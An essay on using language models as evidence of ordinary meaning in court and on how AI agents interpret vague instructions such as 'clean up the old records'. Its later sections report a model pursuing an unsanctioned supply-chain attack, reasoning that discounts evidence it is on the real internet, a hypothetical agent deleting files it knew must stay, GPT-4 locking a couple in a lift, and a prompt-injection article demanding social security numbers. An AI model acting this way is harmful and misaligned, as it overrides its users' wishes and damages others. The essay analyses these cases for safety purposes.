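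Whether a language model is good enough to tell a judge what words ordinarily mean depends on what else the judge could use. Like the model, a typical survey participant disagrees with the majority some of the time, and in a close scenario nearly half of participants do. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Eric Martínez surveyed judges, lawyers and lay people on real disputes about ordinary meaning. He found that GPT-4 gave the same answer as most lay people on 78 percent of the questions, and concluded that models match the public's views at least as well as the courts do. Purushothama and colleagues accept that his figures are broadly compatible with theirs, but disagree with him about whether matching the courts is good enough.

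One of GPT-4's worst apparent mistakes may be due to its prompt. Belinda's home insurance covers "Escape of Water", which it defines as a sudden flow of water from an internal source such as a burst pipe. She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, and the tub cracks and the paint ruins the walls. Only 17 percent of people said the policy covered the damage, presumably because paint isn't water, while GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered". But the prompt limited the question to "just how 'internal source' would be understood". A bathtub is an internal source, so "covered" is a fair answer to that narrower question.

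All these models are old by late 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-2, the smallest, from 2019. Seven of the 15 had no training in following instructions, so their poor handling of questions is unsurprising. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because Newsom had argued that the sheer amount of training text makes a model a good guide to ordinary meaning, and models with little or no further training are a fair test of that argument. The models failed the test, though whether later training fixes the problem is a separate question.

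### Two thousand paraphrases

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, the law professor Jonathan Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes that Arbel and Hoffman had used. He then measured how strongly several models' answers favoured one side or the other. He concluded that the judgments are highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt, the choice of model and the way the researcher extracts an answer.

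Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, reply that he reported how much the models' leanings varied but not how often the verdict changed. They calculate from his figures that GPT-4.1 gave the less common verdict for at most 1.8 percent of the paraphrases in one dispute, at most 3 percent in another, and 2 to 9 percent in a third. In the other two, the figures were 28 to 52 percent and 31 to 47 percent, close to an even split. They point out that all five disputes are among the most contested questions that reach appeals courts.

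A model whose answers vary on a hard case may be working well, because reasonable people waver on such cases too. But hard cases are the ones where a judge would want help, and a judge who types one question into a chatbot gets one answer, with no sign that rewording the question might change it. Choi's two measures of a model's leanings also gave very different results. In one dispute, the first implied that the verdict changed for at least 28 percent of the paraphrases, and the second implied that it changed for at most 3.5 percent.

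Even a small rate of change matters if the person asking wants a particular answer. Critics call it "prompt shopping" when someone varies a prompt until the model gives the desired reply. Suppose only 2 percent of phrasings favour the insurer. A lawyer who tries 50 of them has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one:

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

If 30 percent of phrasings favour the insurer, and each succeeds or fails independently, trying five gives an 83 percent chance of at least one answer for the insurer. A judge can unintentionally select an answer in the same way, by rewording a question when the first answer seems odd. Waldon and colleagues describe changes to a prompt that led to opposite answers but were so subtle that a judge might make them by accident.

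Judges can already choose the dictionary that supports their preferred reading, and they would have far more prompts to choose from. But prompts are quick to run, so a court could require something it can't with dictionaries: thousands of neutral paraphrases and a report of how many favoured each side. The report would show that an answer produced by only 2 percent of the prompts was unrepresentative. Someone would still have to write the paraphrases, and Choi's method of having a model write them sometimes changes more than the wording.

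Arbel and Hoffman's remedy is a "choice of model" clause, in which the parties to a contract agree on a model before any dispute arises. This would stop them from shopping for a favorable model, but they could still shop for a favorable prompt unless the clause fixed that too. The clause also suits short contracts better than long ones, because a twenty-year lease could easily outlive the model it names. Google had renamed the chatbot Newsom consulted in *Snell* by the time Waldon and colleagues wrote about the case. The remedy also doesn't reach the statutes that courts are arguing about now, since Congress put no such clause in them.

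### Do newer models do better?

Newer models seem to be steadier. Dawson Petersen, Purushothama and Nathan Schneider (2026) tested GPT-5 on materials based on the same insurance scenarios, with new human answers. According to Purushothama and colleagues' summary, GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes in phrasing when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still didn't correlate well with people's. A steadier model makes prompt shopping harder, but it doesn't make the answer right. Grimmelman and colleagues' two gaps are therefore separate, and developers have so far had more success with the first, sensitivity to phrasing.

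The improvement may not extend to every model. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal questions as a calm lay person would ask them, and then as a distressed one would. The rewording barely affected at least one of the three frontier models tested, but others were much more sensitive to it. A judge therefore can't assume that a new model will answer consistently across wordings just because another one does.

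Choi also asked people and models questions such as "Is a taco a sandwich?" Arbel and Hoffman calculate that the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away, Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 24.1. They use this result to defend the models, and it is a good defence if the alternative is a single judge's intuition.

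On these figures, asking a chatbot is about as informative as asking one person, which is a poor defence of chatbots if the alternative is a survey. People's errors partly cancel out when we average their answers. If the errors are independent, the average of 30 people will be about 4 points from the average of everyone, since 22 divided by the square root of 30 is about 4. Asking GPT-4.1 another 29 times won't help nearly as much, because it will mostly repeat the same error.

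*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots (2026)* compared people's and models' answers to 25 hard legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were usually within the range of people's answers. On 19 questions they leaned detectably to one side, though the difference was extreme on only four. The models' answers also varied much less than people's and were more favourable to governments and corporations.

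These questions were about reasonableness, not the meanings of words, but both findings would matter in a case like Snell's. Insurance disputes usually have a company on one side, so even a slight lean would push many cases in the same direction, whereas individual judges' quirks differ. The lack of variety could hide the most important fact about a disputed word, which is that people disagree about it. If 60 percent of people think "physically restrained" covers a gunman and 40 percent don't, the phrase is unclear, and in a criminal case the defendant should perhaps get the benefit of the doubt. A model that always gave the majority's answer would make the phrase look clear.

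More encouragingly, Arbel and Hoffman report that Johannes Kruse used language models to accurately simulate 2,835 people's answers to questions about ordinary meaning, and that stronger models did better. These people were apparently the participants in Tobia's largest experiment. A court could use such results to choose a model and a phrasing that work well on words with known survey answers, then use both on a new word. This is probably the most promising way to use a chatbot as evidence of ordinary meaning. It still requires surveys, and their answers must not be in the training text, because the model could have memorised them.

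General legal tests provide weaker evidence on this question. *LegalBench (2023)*, a large collection of legal tasks, includes one in which a model predicts whether lay people think an insurance policy covers a claim. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall score, 88.56 percent, in Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) rankings. But that score combines many kinds of legal reasoning, so a model could earn it and still misjudge what the public understands by "accessory".

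### Hiding a term and asking for it back

Arbel and Hoffman found a way to make an answer key for legal meaning. Critics have argued that nobody has one, so no experiment can prove an interpretation correct. Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, removed a term that the parties had negotiated, described an event that would make the term important, and asked readers to predict the missing term. Lay people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did slightly better, practising lawyers got 59 percent, and language models got 88 percent.

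The models could have predicted the term from what such contracts usually contain or from the rest of the document. Arbel and Hoffman tried to separate the two. When they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. When they rewrote other terms to favour the opposite side, the predictions moved accordingly. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work and one-third from the contract's wording.

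The models did worse on unusual terms, as one would expect from anything that relies on what is common. They were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. That was still better than any group of people did. But if half the contracts in a court's caseload had unusual terms, the models' accuracy would fall from 88 percent to about 80 percent.

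The experiment also comes much closer to testing intended meaning than the ordinary meaning of a word, because it measures whether a reader can recover what two particular parties agreed. It is impressive evidence that models can infer intentions from a document, but it doesn't show whether "landscaping" ordinarily includes trampolines, which is what Newsom wanted to know.

Recovering a term that was removed from a contract doesn't quite show what to do when a contract is actually silent. Arbel and Hoffman argue that if readers can recover a term the parties wrote, they can probably recover many terms the parties would have written. But a removed term may leave traces, because the parties drafted and priced the rest of the deal around it, while a term nobody discussed leaves none. Arbel and Hoffman accept that there is no shared intention to find when the parties stayed silent because they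 couldn't agree.

They would have judges disclose the model, prompt and settings to both sides before relying on a prediction, so that either side can challenge it. They also warn against using the method for one-off deals between people outside the commercial mainstream. In one Florida case, an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel disagreed about whether his Passover engagement obliged the hotel to hold a second Seder, the ritual meal. Orthodox and Reform Jews follow different customs on this, and the answer depended on which custom the parties had in mind, not on which is more common in hotel contracts.

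## Does an AI system given a goal find the sense its user intended?

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, send emails or spend money. If it misunderstands a word, it may act on the misunderstanding before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake gives a bad answer that the user can ignore. Suppose an office manager tells an agent with access to all the company's files to "clean up the old records".

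Common usage could mislead the agent about what a word means. "Clean up" can mean delete, but it can also mean put in order, or correct, as when an analyst cleans up misspelled names in a table. "Records" means files or database entries in most offices, but at a radio station it might mean a digitised collection of LPs. Large models are good at choosing the right sense when the context points to it.

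Suppose the agent correctly concludes that the manager wants the client files put in order. It still has to decide how old a file must be to count as "old", and what to do with a ten-year-old file on a current client. Instructions like this are underspecified, meaning they leave something for the follower to decide. No sense of "old" specifies a number of years, so an agent that knows nothing else about the company will probably choose what people usually choose.

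The agent could make choices that suit a typical office and still miss the manager's purpose. Most people who clean up files want to save space or find things faster, but this manager may be preparing for a tax audit, where the old records matter most. Or the company may have a legal duty to erase its data on former clients, which archiving the files would not fulfill. The purpose can also change which sense of the words is right, because a manager with a duty to erase data probably did mean "delete".

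### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes almost the same example. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), an assistant asked to "clean up my desktop" deletes all the files. The Model Spec classes this as pursuing the wrong goal, as distinct from pursuing the right goal badly. The document has changed since then, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* up to August 2026 mention no change to its rules on finding a user's intent and limiting side effects.

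Under those rules, a model should consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording. When a user pastes in an error message with no instruction, they probably want an explanation. If they paste in code with its failed tests, they probably want the code fixed. If a developer sets up a model as an agent for a recipe app and a user asks for sports news, OpenAI wants the model to decline and offer help with cooking. The developer never mentioned sports, but the request goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions.

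OpenAI also limits what a model may do with the purpose it infers. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest ways to raise the problem, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative. Similarly, an agent that learns about the tax audit should use that fact to decide which files to keep, but it shouldn't start writing to the tax office. This limit seems sensible because errors accumulate as an agent moves further from what the user asked for. If it has a 90 percent chance of being right about the purpose, and then a 90 percent chance of being right that an extra step would serve that purpose, it has only an 81 percent chance of being right about both.

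When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI tells its models to assume that the user has roughly the goals of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. This is close to the courts' idea of an ordinary reader, and it deliberately substitutes what people usually want for what this user wants, which is unknown. It makes sense as a starting point because the usual meaning is the best guess when nothing is known about the person. But it works worst for people whose situation is unusual, such as an office manager who may well have a duty to keep invoices for years that the average person doesn't have. OpenAI therefore treats the assumption only as a default, and anything the user or developer has stated or implied overrides it.

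According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude focused on explicit principles and guardrails rather than on judgment about the situation. In the January 2026 constitution, Anthropic instead asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, and someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

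Both companies want their models to infer unstated wishes without inferring too many. Neither gives a general test for how many is too many, and it is hard to see how either could. They rely mostly on examples to show where the limit lies, much as the law relies on decided cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar comparison, arguing that a written constitution can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to clarify it.

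### When an agent should ask

If the user's intent remains unclear, OpenAI tells the model to make a safe guess or give an answer that works on several interpretations, while stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. For example, the question "Is the tooth fairy real?" could come from an adult or from a child at a parent's keyboard. OpenAI recommends answering that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't, then mentioning the special feeling of finding a surprise in the morning. This answer is slightly evasive, but it avoids spoiling the belief for a child.

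An agent often can't be evasive in this way, because a file is either deleted or not. For agents, OpenAI recommends keeping the expected irreversible cost of a misunderstanding as low as possible. A simple version of the rule is to ask when

$$P(\text{misunderstanding}) \times \text{cost of the mistake} > \text{cost of asking}$$

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the manager doesn't want the old files deleted, and that replacing them would take 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. Deleting them without asking would lose 240 minutes on average, while asking takes perhaps one minute. If the agent instead moves the files to an archive, and moving them back would take five minutes, the same chance of error would lose half a minute on average, so the agent may as well go ahead. It is equally unsure of what the manager meant in both cases, so the decision to ask depends mainly on whether the manager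 can undo the result.

OpenAI applies this even to fairly explicit requests. In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and to delete "old promotional emails from the last 6 months". In the recommended reply, the assistant proposes to show a list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. In the unacceptable reply, it agrees and starts work.

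The request to delete emails from the last six months is less plain than it looks. Those emails are not very old, and people who clear out old mail more often want to remove whatever is *older* than six months. This counts against the objection that the user did say "deleting" and that an assistant which questions plain words will soon become tiresome. The recommended reply doesn't clarify which period the user meant, but it prevents permanent loss because the user can recover the wrong emails from the archive. Unlike a clarifying question, a reversible action can therefore protect the user from a misunderstanding that nobody has noticed.

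Asking too often also makes questions less useful. OpenAI warns that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. If the office manager approves nine requests in ten without reading them, asking before the deletion reduces the expected loss only from 240 minutes to about 216.

For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the agent and user to agree in advance on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In OpenAI's example, a user wants the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, but doesn't mention a budget or a preference for direct flights. The assistant proposes non-stop flights and a limit of $4,000, and asks for corrections before it books anything. Correcting a proposal takes the user less effort than answering a series of open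 questions. Once they agree on a scope, the agent has to stay within it, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest.

Such a proposal lists only the assumptions that the agent has recognized as assumptions. An agent that takes "records" to mean invoices may propose a careful plan for the invoices, with a cut-off date and a backup, without listing that interpretation as something to check. The manager can still notice the mistake if the plan is specific enough, which is a good reason to show the plan even when the agent has no questions. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model in ChatGPT that can present a plan at the start and let the user redirect it while it works.

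### What an agent can see that a corpus can't show

There is good reason to expect an agent to do much better than a corpus search, because it can see much of the situation that a concordance line leaves out. An agent in the company's files might find a message from the manager mentioning an audit next week, a written policy on how long to keep invoices, and a folder called "Archive 2024" from the last time someone did this job. Unlike a count of how English speakers in general use "clean up", this evidence is about the company itself.

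The agent can also ask the office manager, who is probably available, what the instruction meant, whereas judges can't ask the Congress of 1968 whether it was thinking about glove compartments. Developers also train models on people's reactions to their answers, so if a model regularly misunderstood ordinary requests, it would get low ratings and training would change it. A corpus isn't corrected in this way when a judge draws the wrong conclusion from it.

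These advantages probably explain why people can use agents at all with such short instructions, but each has limits. OpenAI points out that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with the result. For example, the manager may have discussed the audit on the phone. A long conversation can also exceed what the model can process. ChatGPT then drops part of it, and the user may not realise which part is gone.

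The user's history has a weakness similar to that of word counts. The "Archive 2024" folder shows what the company did last time, so it is in effect a very small corpus from the right source. It is a good guide if the manager wants the same thing again. But if the company has since received a demand to erase someone's data, following the old pattern would be a mistake, and the more consistently the company had archived its files, the more confident the agent would be in making it.

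Files can also mislead because other people write them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to email to colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. OpenAI's general rule is that quoted text, web pages and tool outputs carry no authority of their own, but the user pasted this text without quotation marks, so it isn't obvious which words are the user's. OpenAI recommends that the assistant summarise the article and ask whether the user wants the emails forwarded. A note in the company's files that reads "delete everything before 2020" calls for the same caution, because it may be evidence of what someone once wanted but isn't an instruction from the manager.

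Finally, training on raters' reactions teaches a model what raters approve of, including text that feels familiar. A rater who sees a neat summary of a file clean-up may also be unable to tell that one of the files should have been left where it was.

A more capable agent should be able to resolve more ambiguities from the same files, for example by realising that a message about auditors bears on a request about old records. But OpenAI argues that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models grow more capable and act more independently. One reason is presumably that people give capable agents more to do and check them less. Another is that ability helps only when there is an answer to find. OpenAI accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but argues that it can't by itself settle a trade-off between values. If the manager has never thought about whether the company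 should keep notes on a former client's illness, searching the files won't reveal what the manager intended, though a question might prompt the manager to decide.

### Ambiguity collapse

Some words have several defensible interpretations even when we know everything about the situation. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) examine what happens when a language model settles on one interpretation without showing that there was a choice. They call this "ambiguity collapse" and exclude cases in which one sense is clearly correct, so an agent that sensibly interprets "records" as files would not count.

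One of their examples is an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" to comply with a law. In 2023, it asked ChatGPT about its catalogue instead of reviewing every book. The Bible is a borderline case, since it contains passages that allude to sex. Once the model answers yes or no, nobody looking at the list can see that the case was borderline or why. Another example is an employer who asks a model for the most qualified candidate in a pile of applications. "Qualified" might refer to productivity, leadership or working well with others. The model may choose one of these meanings and return a name, and the employer may believe that it merely reported a fact.

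People and courts also settle on one interpretation all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models are different because a few systems answer an enormous number of people, users tend to treat the polished reply as final, and nobody can appeal against it. The first reason seems the most important. A thousand managers who each decide what "old" means will choose a range of cut-offs, some of them foolish. If they rely on the same model, they may all get the same cut-off, and it may suit none of their industries in particular.

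Arjun Arunasalam and colleagues (2025) gave people and models everyday tasks that depend on taste or judgment. The models consistently made their own trade-offs between values instead of reproducing people's preferences. This suggests that when an instruction is underspecified, the detail a model fills in isn't always even the usual human choice.

The argument is mainly conceptual, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't estimate how often collapse does harm. They accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful. Their remedies also suit answers better than actions. A chatbot can list three meanings of "qualified", which they would like interfaces to do more often, but an agent asked to "clean up" can't carry out three interpretations on the same file. The closest it can come is to choose an action that leaves the alternatives open, such as archiving files and noting what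 it moved.

### Do models agree about the rules written for them?

The constitutions that developers write for their models are also instructions, often much vaguer ones than "clean up the old records". *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger mentions that the city is in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and then a couple gets in and insists on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locks the couple in the lift to keep them safe, but releases them some time later, reasoning that keeping them there risks doing more harm than good.

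He and colleagues adapted 56 such rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution to measure how much models disagree about them. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training with such a list, a model criticises and revises responses using a randomly chosen rule. Later, a model judges which of two responses fits a rule better, and these judgments shape the model being trained. If one judge interprets "harm" to include hurt feelings and another interprets it as only physical injury, the choice of judge will affect how the finished model behaves.

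He and colleagues showed five openly available models a sample of real conversations between people and chatbots, and asked whether the chatbot's response complied with each rule. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On two rules, this happened in more than 85 percent of them. One required the response to show a desire only for humanity's benefit, and the other to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

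Five models that answered yes or no at random would all agree in only one conversation in 16, so they would fail to agree in 94 percent of conversations. The worst two rules come close to that rate. The figure of half is less alarming than it sounds, because even if each model independently gave an unusual answer only 13 percent of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the conversations (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5).

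He and colleagues probably added to the disagreement by rewording the rules. Under Anthropic's original rules, a model chooses the better of two responses, for example the one that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". In the reworded version, a response *must* support and encourage those things. A model can compare two responses by that standard, but it is much harder to judge whether a single response, such as a soup recipe, supports brotherhood. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how to treat a rule that is irrelevant to the conversation.

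Their second experiment makes this more likely. They had a program revise five of the rules to reduce disagreement. One model then applied each version to 5,000 conversations using twelve different approaches to interpretation borrowed from law, such as keeping to the narrow wording or following the broad purpose. For each conversation they calculated

$$D = -\sum_{v} p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the twelve approaches that led to verdict $v$. $D$ is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split evenly, and a single dissent among the twelve gives 0.41. The table shows the averages.

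| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
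| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The reductions are large, but the revision achieves agreement by removing a duty to speak up. The soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so interpreters could reasonably disagree about whether it meets the original rule. It passes the revised rule because it obviously doesn't promote torture. A chatbot that listened politely to a user's plans for cruelty, without encouraging them, might also comply with the revised rule.

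The last two revisions may instead lead the approaches to agree that a soup recipe breaks the rule, because it clearly doesn't prioritise reducing global risks. If all twelve agree, the measure counts that as a success. Most of the seven people who reviewed these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a revised rule will match what the rulemaker intended.

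When a narrow and a broad interpretation of a rule led to opposite verdicts, all five models leaned on average towards the broad one. Exceptions included a rule against toxic, racist and sexist responses, which most of the models applied narrowly. Telling all five to use the same approach to interpretation usually reduced disagreement on the most disputed rules, though some approaches did not help with every rule. Someone still has to decide which approach the rule's author would have wanted.

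Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that He and colleagues treat disagreement as noise to remove. They think the 85 percent figure for "humanity's benefit" shows that reasonable people can disagree about what the phrase requires, and that it would be more worrying if all the models agreed, because nobody would notice that the models had made a choice. The first point relies too heavily on the 85 percent figure, since at least some of it probably comes from soup recipes rather than moral philosophy. The second point is good and applies to any method that measures success by agreement.

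Whether disagreement is worth preserving also depends on whose instruction it is. Nobody can say on everyone's behalf what "humanity's benefit" means, but the office manager can explain what "clean up" meant. The manager would be baffled by an agent that presented the question as open to lasting debate.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an online content moderation system, presented by Dave Willner, in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who wrote the policy, who may need to clarify it. An agent could similarly plan a job from several paraphrases of "clean up the old records" and ask the manager about any file that only some of the plans would delete. The sensitivity to wording that makes a chatbot's answer poor evidence in court would then help the agent notice where an instruction may be unclear,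 though it would not reveal an assumption that all the plans shared.

### Knowing what the user wants and doing something else

An agent can find the sense its user intended and still not act on it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2026, examines why Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that other people's programs depend on. A model that does this may have understood its instructions.

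Anthropic found two recurring problems when it investigated similar incidents involving its own models. One was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to ignore or misinterpret evidence that it was working on the real internet. Biased reasoning is harder to classify than recklessness because it is a failure to understand the situation, but more information would not necessarily have corrected it, since Claude already had the evidence. OpenAI's rule for this case is that a model should act as if its side effects are real unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise, even if it is probably in a simulation.

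The same thing could happen with the old records. Suppose the manager also wants the clean-up to free half of the company's storage. The agent might correctly note in its plan that the tax files have to stay, find that it can't reach the target without deleting them, and delete them anyway. A larger corpus, a better dictionary or a clearer instruction would not have prevented this, and neither would asking the manager, because the agent already knew that the tax files had to stay.

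Tests of understanding therefore can't show by themselves how an agent will behave. Even if a model chose the right sense of every word in a test and explained perfectly what the manager wanted, we would still have to watch what it did with the files. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right responses in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

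Some safeguards work even if we don't know which kind of failure to expect. OpenAI recommends recording the agreed scope of a task in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, so that the platform running the agent can enforce it. If the permitted tools don't include deletion, the agent can't delete the tax files, whether it misunderstood the manager's instruction or understood and disregarded it. But the restriction would also stop the agent from erasing the former clients' data, even if the manager wanted that.
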